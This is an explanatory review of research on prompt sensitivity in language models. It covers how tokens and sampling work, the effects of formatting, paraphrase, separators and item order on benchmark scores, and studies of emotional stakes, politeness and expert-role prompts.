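# How minor prompt wording and fictional framing change the answers of language models

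## What a prompt does, and what counts as a minor change to it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its prompt is all the text it has before it answers, and its answer is a continuation of that text. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the wording of the prompt changes but the task does not. It matters to people who use these models and to people who compare them, because a test usually uses one wording and produces one score. Researchers have tried changes as small as a comma or a line break. They have also tried odder ones, and in a 2024 experiment a prompt written as a Star Trek scene produced good results in school mathematics. To judge such a result, readers need some idea of how a model gets from prompt to answer and which changes leave the task the same.

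### From prompt to answer

One short word problem can serve as the example throughout. Aku invites four friends to his tenth birthday. His mother buys three packages of 25 cookies, and the children share all the cookies equally. How many does each child eat? The answer is 15, because there are 75 cookies and five children, including Aku.

Before anything else happens, a program splits the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and spaces and line breaks count as well. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, in which every position can draw only on the positions to its left. As Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe it, the list at the last position (its hidden state) supplies the prediction: the model uses it to give every token in its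 vocabulary a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

Here z(w) is the score of token w, the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the end of the text. It then repeats the calculation on the longer text, continuing until it draws a special token that marks the end.

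Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. If one token is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is four times as probable at T = 0.5 and only about 1.4 times as probable at T = 2. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Researchers call this greedy decoding and use it when they want the same prompt to give the same answer each time. At higher temperatures, the model may answer Aku's problem with 15 on one run and 18 on the next, but the prompt hasn't changed, so this variation is not prompt sensitivity.

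The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each of these depends on the prompt. No separate step reduces the prompt to its meaning and discards the wording, so a synonym or an extra space changes the tokens the model computes with and, at least slightly, all the probabilities that follow. Usually this hardly matters, because a token with a probability of 95% remains the most likely. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small shift can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

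Aku's problem contains such a point. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, gave it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whose solution began "There are 4 friends". The most probable next token was a comma. After the comma, the model moved on to the packages, left out the birthday boy, divided 75 by 4 and rounded 18.75 down to 18. The word "invited" was also among the top three candidates. When it came next instead, the model continued with "plus Aku", counted five children and answered 15. The researchers caused this switch without editing the prompt, by adjusting the model's internal state to weaken its tendency to choose common tokens. They offer the case as an illustration, but it shows how close the model was to the other answer.

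It is harder to say how common such forks are. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for them in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took one answer per question, went through it token by token, and at each position tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten), generating 30 new continuations from each. In 27% of the school mathematics problems, the distribution of final answers changed abruptly at some point. One of these shifts depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by", neither of which has any bearing on the arithmetic. In the same problem, the correct answer was the most probable outcome at the start but had disappeared from the distribution partway through. The sample was only 30 problems, since the method uses about a million tokens per answer, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. Newer models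 can sometimes recover. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how a model trained to reason at length reconsiders earlier steps after words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

### What else goes into a prompt, and how answers become scores

A prompt is rarely just the question. Developers usually put a system message before the question to set the model's role or give general instructions, such as to solve arithmetic problems and reply in English. (OpenAI's newer reasoning models use a "developer message" instead.) The prompt may then include few-shot examples, which are solved examples of the same kind of task. For instance, two other problems about sharing things out, each with its solution, might come before Aku's problem.

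The model can reply with a bare number, or it can write out its working first, which is called a chain of thought. For the Aku problem, theSteps would be 3 × 25 = 75 cookies, 4 + 1 = 5 children, and 75 ÷ 5 = 15. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so the text already contains the 75 and the 5 when the model reaches the division. A developer can also write the first words of the reply, called an answer prefix, and leave the model to continue from them. After the prefix "The number of children is", the model has to give the number of children before it does anything else.

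Aku's problem comes from GSM8K, a 2021 set of school-level word problems with numerical answers that much of the research on prompt wording uses. Its test portion has 1,319 problems, so one percentage point is about 13 problems. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), the test problems typically take three or four simple steps. The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if the final number equals the reference, here 15. A reply that counts the cookies and the children correctly but divides incorrectly gets no credit, while one that reaches 15 by luck gets full credit. The scoring program also has to find the final number in the reply, which is another source of error.

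Prompt sensitivity can mean a change in this score, in individual answers, or in the probabilities of individual tokens. Liu and Chu define it for a single next token, as the difference between the logarithms of that token's probability under two prompts with the same meaning. Suppose the probability of "15" at the end of the working is 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another. The difference is about 0.4, so the model is sensitive by their measure, but under greedy decoding it answers 15 both times and the score does not change. Accuracy also stays the same if a new wording turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right.

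### Four kinds of minor change

Researchers have not agreed on which prompt changes count as minor. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups together changes to punctuation, the order of few-shot examples, wording, and the presence or absence of instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measures formatting and paraphrase separately. The experiments are easier to follow if four kinds of change are kept apart.

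Changes of form leave the words of the question as they are. They include changes to spacing, capital letters, punctuation and the order of the prompt's parts, as well as typing errors. Writing "QUESTION:" instead of "Question:" above Aku's problem is a change of form, and so is swapping the two solved examples in front of it. In their experiment, Su and colleagues changed only the single character that separates one example from the next.

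A paraphrase makes the same request in different words, as when "Calculate the number of cookies that each child will eat" becomes "How many cookies does each child eat?" Linguists sort paraphrases by whether the change is in word choice, sentence structure or word form, and *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) uses these types to examine which changes affect models most. Paraphrasing is also the easiest way to alter the task by accident. If "the children" becomes "his friends", Aku no longer gets any cookies and the answer is 18.75.

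Added sentences may carry no information about the task. Examples include praise, threats, a statement that much depends on the answer, a persona prompt such as "You are a mathematics professor", and fictional framing. A prompt could set Aku's problem on a starship whose captain urgently needs the number of cookies per child, and there would still be 75 cookies and five children. Such sentences add to the meaning of the prompt as a whole but don't change the question. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) likewise lists irrelevant context beside formatting among the changes that preserve "the nominal task".

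A change to the story alters the wording of the problem itself but keeps the numbers and the relations between them. For example, Aku becomes Maria, the cookies become marbles and the birthday becomes a school fair. Changing the 25 to 30, however, makes a new problem with a new answer.

### Where minor changes stop

A workable test for a minor change is whether the prompt still contains the same relevant facts and still requests the same kind of output by the same procedure. A careful person who received both versions would then have no reason to approach the problem differently. Keeping the correct answer the same is not enough. Adding "Aku eats cookies too" to the problem leaves the answer at 15, but it supplies the one step that the small Llama model missed. Adding "Reply with the number only" also leaves the answer at 15 and adds no fact about cookies, but it tells the model to leave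 out its working.

The best-known phrase to try this on is "Let's think step by step". It has five words, none of them about a particular problem, and Su and colleagues discuss it under minor changes in wording. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested it on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that time. They put the phrase at the start of the answer, which makes it an answer prefix as well as an instruction. The model continued with its working, and a second prompt then included that working and asked for the number with words like "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". In the comparison condition, similar words came straight after the question, so the model had to give the number at once.

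When the model wrote out its working before answering, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. The same change raised the accuracy of Google's much larger PaLM model on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. Written working also made a difference in few-shot prompts. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 15.6% with eight solved examples that gave only the answers and 48.7% with eight that included the working.

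Kojima and colleagues also tried other openings on MultiArith, and their results separate the request for working from the words that express it.

| First words of the answer | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
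| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| (no added words) | 17.7% |

The single word "First," does nearly as well as the full phrase, presumably because a sentence that opens with it has to continue with a step. The remarks about the restaurant and the weather, which are added sentences in the sense above, don't improve the score. So the jump of about 60 points comes from the change of procedure, and by the two-part test "Let's think step by step" is an instruction that alters the task, however short it is. The spread in scores among openings that make the same request does count as prompt sensitivity. For example, the detective wording scores 8.4 points lower than the plain wording, though both call for steps.

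The same distinction applies to praise, roles and invented scenes. A prompt that casts the model as a mathematics professor does not tell it to show its working, but the model may well write more working in that role, and a higher score would then come from the longer working. Researchers who record only final answers cannot distinguish this from an effect of the role itself.

The phrase "think step by step" is now mostly obsolete as a prompting technique. Models trained to reason before they answer write out their working unprompted, and OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning best practices* says the phrase is unnecessary for them and can sometimes hurt. Models without this training also have less to gain from it than text-davinci-002 had. *QuantumBench* (2025) tested step-by-step prompting on ten non-reasoning models with quantum science problems and found generally limited improvements, and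 *General-Reasoner* (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 still writes a chain of thought when its thinking mode is off.

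## Changes of format, order and phrasing: how large the measured effects are

Researchers isolate sensitivity to wording by keeping the procedure fixed and changing only the layout, the order of the parts or the phrasing. They have run many such tests since 2023, with headline figures ranging from a point or two to 76 points. The figures vary partly because the models differ and partly because the measures do. The same set of answers can yield a small number or a large one, depending on the measure.

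### Measuring the same answers in different ways

Suppose a researcher asks one model five arithmetic questions, each in three phrasings, with greedy decoding. The first question is the problem about Aku's cookies. The answers in the table are invented.

| Question | Correct answer | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Phrasing C | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1/3 |
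| 3 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 40 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 40% | mean 0.6 |

Write a(p) for the accuracy under phrasing p, ā for the mean accuracy and n for the number of phrasings. Three common measures are then:

spread = max a(p) − min a(p)

variance = (1/n) Σ (a(p) − ā)²

consistency of a question = (pairs of phrasings with the same answer) / (n(n − 1)/2)

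The spread here is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The mean accuracy is 53.3%, the variance is about 89 squared points, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 9.4 points. Variance takes every phrasing into account, while spread depends only on the best and the worst, so spread can grow but never shrink as the researcher tries more phrasings.

Both measures are calculated from accuracy, so they miss changes in individual answers that cancel out. Phrasings A and B each score 60%, yet the model gets question 3 right only under A and question 4 right only under B. Consistency captures these changes because it compares answers question by question. However, it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so question 5 scores a perfect 1 even though the model gives the same wrong answer all three times.

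A researcher can also pick the best and the worst phrasing separately for each question. The model answers four of the five questions correctly under at least one phrasing, so the "best" score is 80%. It answers only question 1 correctly under all three, so the "worst" score is 20%. The same fifteen answers therefore give a gap of 60 points, three times the spread, although no single phrasing scores either 80% or 20%. Some published figures use one method and some use the other, so comparing their sizes is risky.

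### Formatting alone

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined spread in the first of these two ways and applied it to prompt layout. Their program builds prompt formats from a small grammar in which each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a blank for the text. It varies the capitalization, separators, spacing between fields and numbering of options, so "(A)" may become "[A]" or a Roman numeral, but it doesn't change the words.

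The researchers took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, drew ten formats at random for each, and kept the instruction and the few-shot examples fixed. Running every format on every question would have cost too much, so the program used half of a fixed budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, testing the likeliest candidates on more questions.

The largest spread, which is often quoted, was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The median across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points, though a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. The spread remained significant with larger models, more few-shot examples and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions).

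By default, Sclar and colleagues counted the permitted answer that the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model could not lose points for a clumsily worded reply. When they scored it by matching the text of its reply instead, the spreads grew.

Formats also changed which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so a test with either format alone would have shown a clear winner.

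### Paraphrased instructions

The same problem appears when the words change. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand and kept 84% to 90% of them, or roughly 175 to 240 phrasings per task. For 14 further tasks they used phrasings that people had written after the models' training, in case the models had already seen the automatic ones. The study covers 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million scored instances. Sixteen of the models were open, and the other four were OpenAI models used in a smaller test.

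The researchers used Kendall's W to measure whether different phrasings ranked the models in the same order. W is 1 when all the rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On fifteen harder tasks it was between 0.63 and 0.87. For 15 of these 25 tasks, the researchers found two valid phrasings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one phrasing and ninth of eleven under another.

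Replacing a single word can produce such changes. Falcon-7B produced a suitable word 81% of the time when the instruction asked for a word that does not "contain" a letter, and 19% of the time when it asked for one that does not "have" it. Only the letter varies in the template, so each percentage covers at most 26 different questions, and the gap amounts to about 16 letters. Which wording worked better also depended on the model. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

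A few results look too extreme to reflect ability. When asked which of two words rhymes with a third, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% with a comma before the two options and 85% with a colon. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 8% score suggests that many answers failed for some reason other than a wrong choice, such as a format that the scoring program rejected. With the comma, the question can also be read as asking for rhymes for all three words. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises the same suspicion about scoring in studies of prompt sensitivity generally.

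In the same study, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place on a rhyming task, with 74%, when each model used its best phrasing, but they averaged 17% and 15% over all phrasings. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that a developer who will write one fixed prompt and test it on fresh questions should use the best score, and that a laboratory describing its model should use the average. The score from the benchmark's own wording is a poor substitute for either. For the four OpenAI models, it was higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

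### The worst prompt for each request

People who chat with a model don't use a fixed template, so Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) paraphrased whole user requests in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each request, people corrected them, and ChatGPT and six open models answered the original and all ten paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better. This gives a win rate, where 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

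| Llama-2-70B-chat | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 32.23% |
| Average of eleven wordings | 29.18% |
| Best wording of each request | 54.86% |
| Worst wording of each request | 9.38% |

The well-known gap of 45.48 points is the difference between the last two rows. Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wording separately for each request, as in the 80% and 20% of the worked example. The 9.38% is the score of a user who happens to choose the worst of eleven wordings for every request. Chance differences between the eleven replies, or between the judge's eleven verdicts, would produce some gap even if wording had no effect. The average score over all the wordings is only three points below the score for the original wording.

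In this test, the larger Llama-2-chat models were no steadier than the smallest. The standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 points for the 7B version, 16.3 for the 13B version and 15.6 for the 70B version. The comparison is a little unfair to the larger models, because the score of a model that wins only a fifth of its comparisons cannot fall as far.

The study does show that bad wordings are hard to spot in advance. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the rankings of wordings agreed only weakly across all seven models (W = 0.24). The 2026 thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* is consistent with this. In four models, it attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the pairing of a phrasing with a particular example.

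### One character, and which item comes first

Few people still use the models behind these older results. Su and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from history to mathematics. They tried 30 separators between few-shot examples, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread (points) |
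|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

These differences were large enough that the researchers could put any of the three smaller open models in first place by choosing the separator. The larger Llama's scores varied only slightly less than the smaller one's on MMLU, and they varied more on a test of everyday knowledge, with a spread of 40 points compared with 29 for the smaller model.

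GPT-4o has the largest spread in the table, 45.6 points, and most of it comes from one separator, the question mark. The model's mean is 69.3% over all 30 separators and about 71% without the question mark, which accounts for more than half of the variance. A question mark after a solved example may not be neutral, since it can look like doubt about the answer. The spread alone does not show that GPT-4o scored similarly with most separators and very poorly with one.

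The models' errors seem to come partly from failing to separate one example from the next. When the researchers added a line naming the separator, Llama-3.1-70B's average on the everyday-knowledge test rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. Further training a small Llama model on randomly varied separators did not help.

Even in a short question, the order of the items can affect the answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, putting every pair in both orders. They also asked each model for the two lengths separately. Comparing those lengths would have given the correct answer more often than the models did when asked directly, so missing knowledge was not the main problem.

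To find out what drove the direct answers, Lehmann and colleagues built balanced sets of questions in which each possible cue pointed to the right answer half the time and was independent of the others. In all ten models, the order of the two names had a stronger effect than how well known the items were or which words usually appear near their names in text. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. The larger models made more use of their own numerical estimates, and chain of thought led models of every size to use them more.

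### Medical questions and gene lists

Two studies from 2026 examine the effects of wording in medicine and biology, where a changed answer could do harm. In both, the conclusions about wording are stronger than the study design supports.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, altered questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, using one program to replace medical terms with synonyms and another to change sentence structure. The paper tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, and two medical models of the older BERT type. On the original questions, 98% to 99% of the replies were valid, compared with about 96% after the synonym changes and 93% to 95% after the structural changes.

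Alkaeed concludes that such models cannot be relied on in clinics. A loss of about five points on old models supports this only modestly, and it is unclear how much of the loss comes from wording. One of the paper's example synonym swaps changes the meaning, replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). The paper reports 100 trials per condition, but percentages such as 99.23% cannot be shares of 100 single answers, so the number of replies behind them is also unclear.

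In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three much newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same table of statistics on genes in lung cancer samples. In the test of wording, the models had to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0, and the repeated runs gave almost identical lists. She then compared the lists from two prompts that she describes as semantically equivalent, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

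| Model | Jaccard index between the two prompts | Shared genes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

Gemini 3 thus gave one stable list under the first prompt and an almost entirely different stable list under the second. Checking a model by running the same prompt again does not show what another wording would produce.

However, the result is weak evidence of sensitivity to minor changes, because the two prompts give different instructions. The first is to use both the size of the effect and the statistical evidence. The second is to rank mainly by size and use the statistical evidence only to break ties. Riasat acknowledges a difference in emphasis. The change counts as a new instruction because a careful person would approach the problem differently, and might well return a different list. Gemini's answer may have changed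 because it followed the new instruction. Claude's perfect agreement is not evidence of quality either, since in another ranking task with the same table it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

### Frontier and reasoning models

For the strongest recent models the evidence is more scattered, and it points in different directions depending on the task.

*Brittlebench* (2026) makes the most general claim, based on applying many kinds of meaning-preserving change to existing tests. Across frontier and open models, these changes lowered average performance by up to about 21%, enough to reorder rankings. The researchers argue that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones, but a model can be sensitive to the same kinds of change as its predecessors and still lose much less from them. Typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU by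 only about 2%.

Typing errors had a larger effect on GPT-4o's score in school mathematics. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model solved 90 of 100 GSM8K problems when it wrote out its working (chain of thought), but 70 when letters in the problems were swapped. Chain of thought had raised its score on the clean problems from 42 to 90, but it did not prevent the drop caused by misspellings.

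Logic puzzles allow the effects of order and phrasing to be separated more cleanly, because a researcher can shuffle or restate the given facts without changing the answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with puzzles about which object stands in front of which. Shuffling the facts changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Some of this loss may come from the small extra step needed to interpret a relation stated from the other side, as when "A is in front of B" becomes "B is behind A".

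The same experiments include a real example of the pattern shown by phrasings A and B in the worked example. When the researchers added irrelevant statements to the puzzles, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of them and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, although the outcome changed on 29.4% of the puzzles. Some of those outcomes might also have changed if the model had been given the same puzzle twice, so 29.4% is an upper limit on the effect of the added statements.

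Answers have changed less in tests of judgement and choice. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended reasoning. Each model gave both versions of a paraphrased moral scenario the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of ten pairs. Reasoning did not make the verdicts more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs without it and on nine with it, though a difference of one pair in ten means very little.

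*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) has a larger sample and more careful paraphrases. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions about what a decision-maker should attend to first. Two other models checked each version for changed meaning, and 262 passed. The researchers detected no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four recent models, but this does not prove that their behaviour is stable. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, one measured rate fell from 36.6% to 30.9%, and the interval for the change runs from a drop of 11.9 points to a rise of 0.8.

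In open-ended invention, by contrast, scores can vary widely with the wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how far a model's inventions depart from familiar forms, tested one creative request in six wordings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 6.57 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Claude scored higher under four of the wordings and Astra under the other two. The average for each rewording comes from ten responses, so some of the variation is chance. A creative request also has no correct answer that every wording should lead to, and a slight difference in meaning that would not matter in arithmetic can legitimately change what the model invents.

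The large, systematic studies of layout and phrasing cover models from 2022 to 2024, mostly small open ones tested on multiple-choice and simple language tasks. Results for models from 2025 and 2026 cover typing errors, logic puzzles, moral verdicts and one creative request, often with a few hundred questions or fewer. No known study of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the other reasoning models of 2026 is comparable to the 53-task formatting study, and none measures how much paraphrasing alone changes their scores on mathematics problems like those in GSM8K.

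## Encouragement, threats, politeness and expert roles

Many users add sentences to their prompts that don't explain how to do the task. They thank the model or insult it, claim that their job depends on the answer, or tell the model that it is a professor. These sentences do different things, though advice on prompting often treats them as one trick. Tone is how the user addresses the model, as in "please" or "you idiot". Stakes are the consequences the user attaches to the answer, such as a tip, a threat or an urgent deadline. A role is who the model is told to answer as. Real prompts often combine the three, as do the 60 hand-written "positive thinking" prompts in the 2024 Star Trek experiment.

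Encouragement, threats, politeness and expert roles are worth distinguishing because they could affect an answer in different ways. Giving the model a role such as mathematics teacher may raise its score simply because it writes out more of its working, whereas "please" doesn't suggest doing so.

### Telling the model that the answer matters

The best-known experiment on stakes is EmotionPrompt. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried adding each of eleven short texts, drawn from psychological theories of motivation, to the end of ordinary prompts. One was "This is very important to my career". Others encouraged the model to believe in its abilities. At least one told it to take another look, which is arguably an instruction to check its work. The researchers tested six models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, and reported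 relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple language tasks and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

The six models' average scores are less dramatic. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to human expert performance.

| Tasks | Original prompt | Average of the eleven additions | Best additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, no solved examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
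| Simple tasks, five solved examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no solved examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

Without solved examples, a typical addition raised the average score on the simple tasks by a third of a point. Three models gained and three lost, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96. With five solved examples, all six models gained, by about two points on average. The scores in the last column are higher because the researchers chose the best additions after seeing the scores, and some of that advantage is luck.

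Even the best additions raised the BIG-Bench average by only 17%, so the 115% cannot be the relative gain in these averages. Relative gains are a poor measure when the starting score is close to zero. With the best additions, Llama 2's BIG-Bench score rose from 0.06 to 2.05, a 34-fold increase, but was still barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues also had 106 people judge open-ended writing by GPT-4, and the emotional prompts raised the ratings for performance, truthfulness and responsibility by 10.9% on average. This finding is separate from the one about accuracy, because readers' ratings can depend on a text's length and style, which don't count in an arithmetic test.

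A later study, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), tested fixed emotional sentences placed before the task. It found that they typically changed average accuracy only slightly, and that the effect varied with the task, the model and the emotion. It concluded that such sentences are not a reliable general-purpose method.

Tips and threats are different because they state a consequence for the model rather than for the user. Li and colleagues tested neither, so EmotionPrompt is not evidence for the popular advice to offer models money or threaten them with harm.

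### Polite and rude prompts

Research on tone has produced contradictory findings. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese and had native speakers rank them. The English tests used 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. GPT-3.5's score fell from 60.0% at the politest level to 51.9% at the rudest, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 55.1% to 28.4%. GPT-4's score rose from 75.8% to 76.5%.

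The two weaker models lost ground almost entirely on the rudest prompt. GPT-3.5 scored between 57.1% and 60.0% at the other seven levels, with no steady rise as the prompts became more polite. In Japanese, it got its best score, 52.0%, at the second-rudest level.

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported the opposite for GPT-4o. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, then put a polite or rude sentence in front of each. The very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The model had to reply with only a letter. Over ten runs, accuracy rose step by step from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral ones and 84.8% for very rude ones.

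Those four points amount to two questions out of 50. GPT-4o got an average of 40.4 right when the prompt was very polite and 42.4 when it was very rude. Dobariya and Kumar report very small p-values for the difference, but their test compares ten runs in each tone, all on the same 50 questions. It supports the claim that GPT-4o answers about two more of these questions correctly when the prompt is very rude, but it cannot show that the same would happen with 50 others. If the wording changes the result on two borderline questions, and each is equally likely to become right or wrong, both will change in the same direction half the time, producing a two-question gap.

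Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They used the two prefixes quoted above, 1,446 exam questions in six subjects from anatomy to law, and three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout). They also ran everything ten times, but averaged the ten runs of each question before comparing the tones question by question. Their uncertainty intervals therefore reflect how much the effect varies between questions, the variation that matters for predicting the effect on new ones.

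The rude prefix did worse than a neutral or polite version in 27 of 36 comparisons, better in 5 and equally well in 4. But the differences were small. When the researchers pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, the very polite version scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than the very rude one.

Four of the 54 comparisons by subject, which include those between polite and neutral prompts, were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The largest of the four differences was in philosophy, where Llama 4 Scout did 3.2 points better with neutral prompts than with rude ones. In the same subject, GPT-4o mini did 2.1 points worse with very polite prompts than with neutral ones. These four differences lie in the middle of their intervals, as they should, though some others printed in the study do not. The study didn't include GPT-4o, so that model may respond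 differently.

### No average effect, large effects on single questions

Averages can hide large changes, but one experiment had enough repetitions to find them. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from Generative AI Labs at the Wharton School, compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. Each model answered each question 100 times per wording. Many answers varied between runs, even though the temperature was 0.

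The researchers then counted how many questions a model passed by three standards: a correct answer in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. For GPT-4o, "please" and "I order" did not differ significantly by any standard. For GPT-4o mini, they differed significantly only by the most lenient standard, where "please" passed about 13 more questions. Removing the line that told the model how to format its answer had a larger effect. It lowered the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini.

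The two wordings produced very different results on some individual questions. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues chose these as the most extreme of 198 questions, which exaggerates the gaps somewhat, but with 100 answers per wording, chance can't plausibly explain differences that large. Such differences barely affect the average because a change of 61 points on one question moves the average over 198 questions by only 0.3 points, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

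This resembles the earlier finding that variability comes largely from the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular question. The effect may have little to do with courtesy, since the two prompts differ in wording as well as politeness, and a second neutral phrasing might have changed the answers to other questions just as much. Users also can't exploit the effect unless they know beforehand which questions the model answers better after "please" and which after an order.

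### Why the politeness studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use "rude" to mean different things. Dobariya and Kumar point out that Yin and colleagues' rudest English prompt included "Answer this question you scumbag!", while the rudest sentences in Dobariya and Kumar's own study are only condescending. "I order you" is blunt but contains no insult. Without the scumbag prompt, the range for GPT-3.5 shrinks from eight points to three, and the results no longer conflict much with those for newer models.

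Some of the variation in results comes from differences between models. The large losses occurred in GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, but not in GPT-4 in the same experiment. Small samples also contribute, since a difference of two questions is four percentage points on a test of 50 questions but less than 0.04 points on a test of 5,700.

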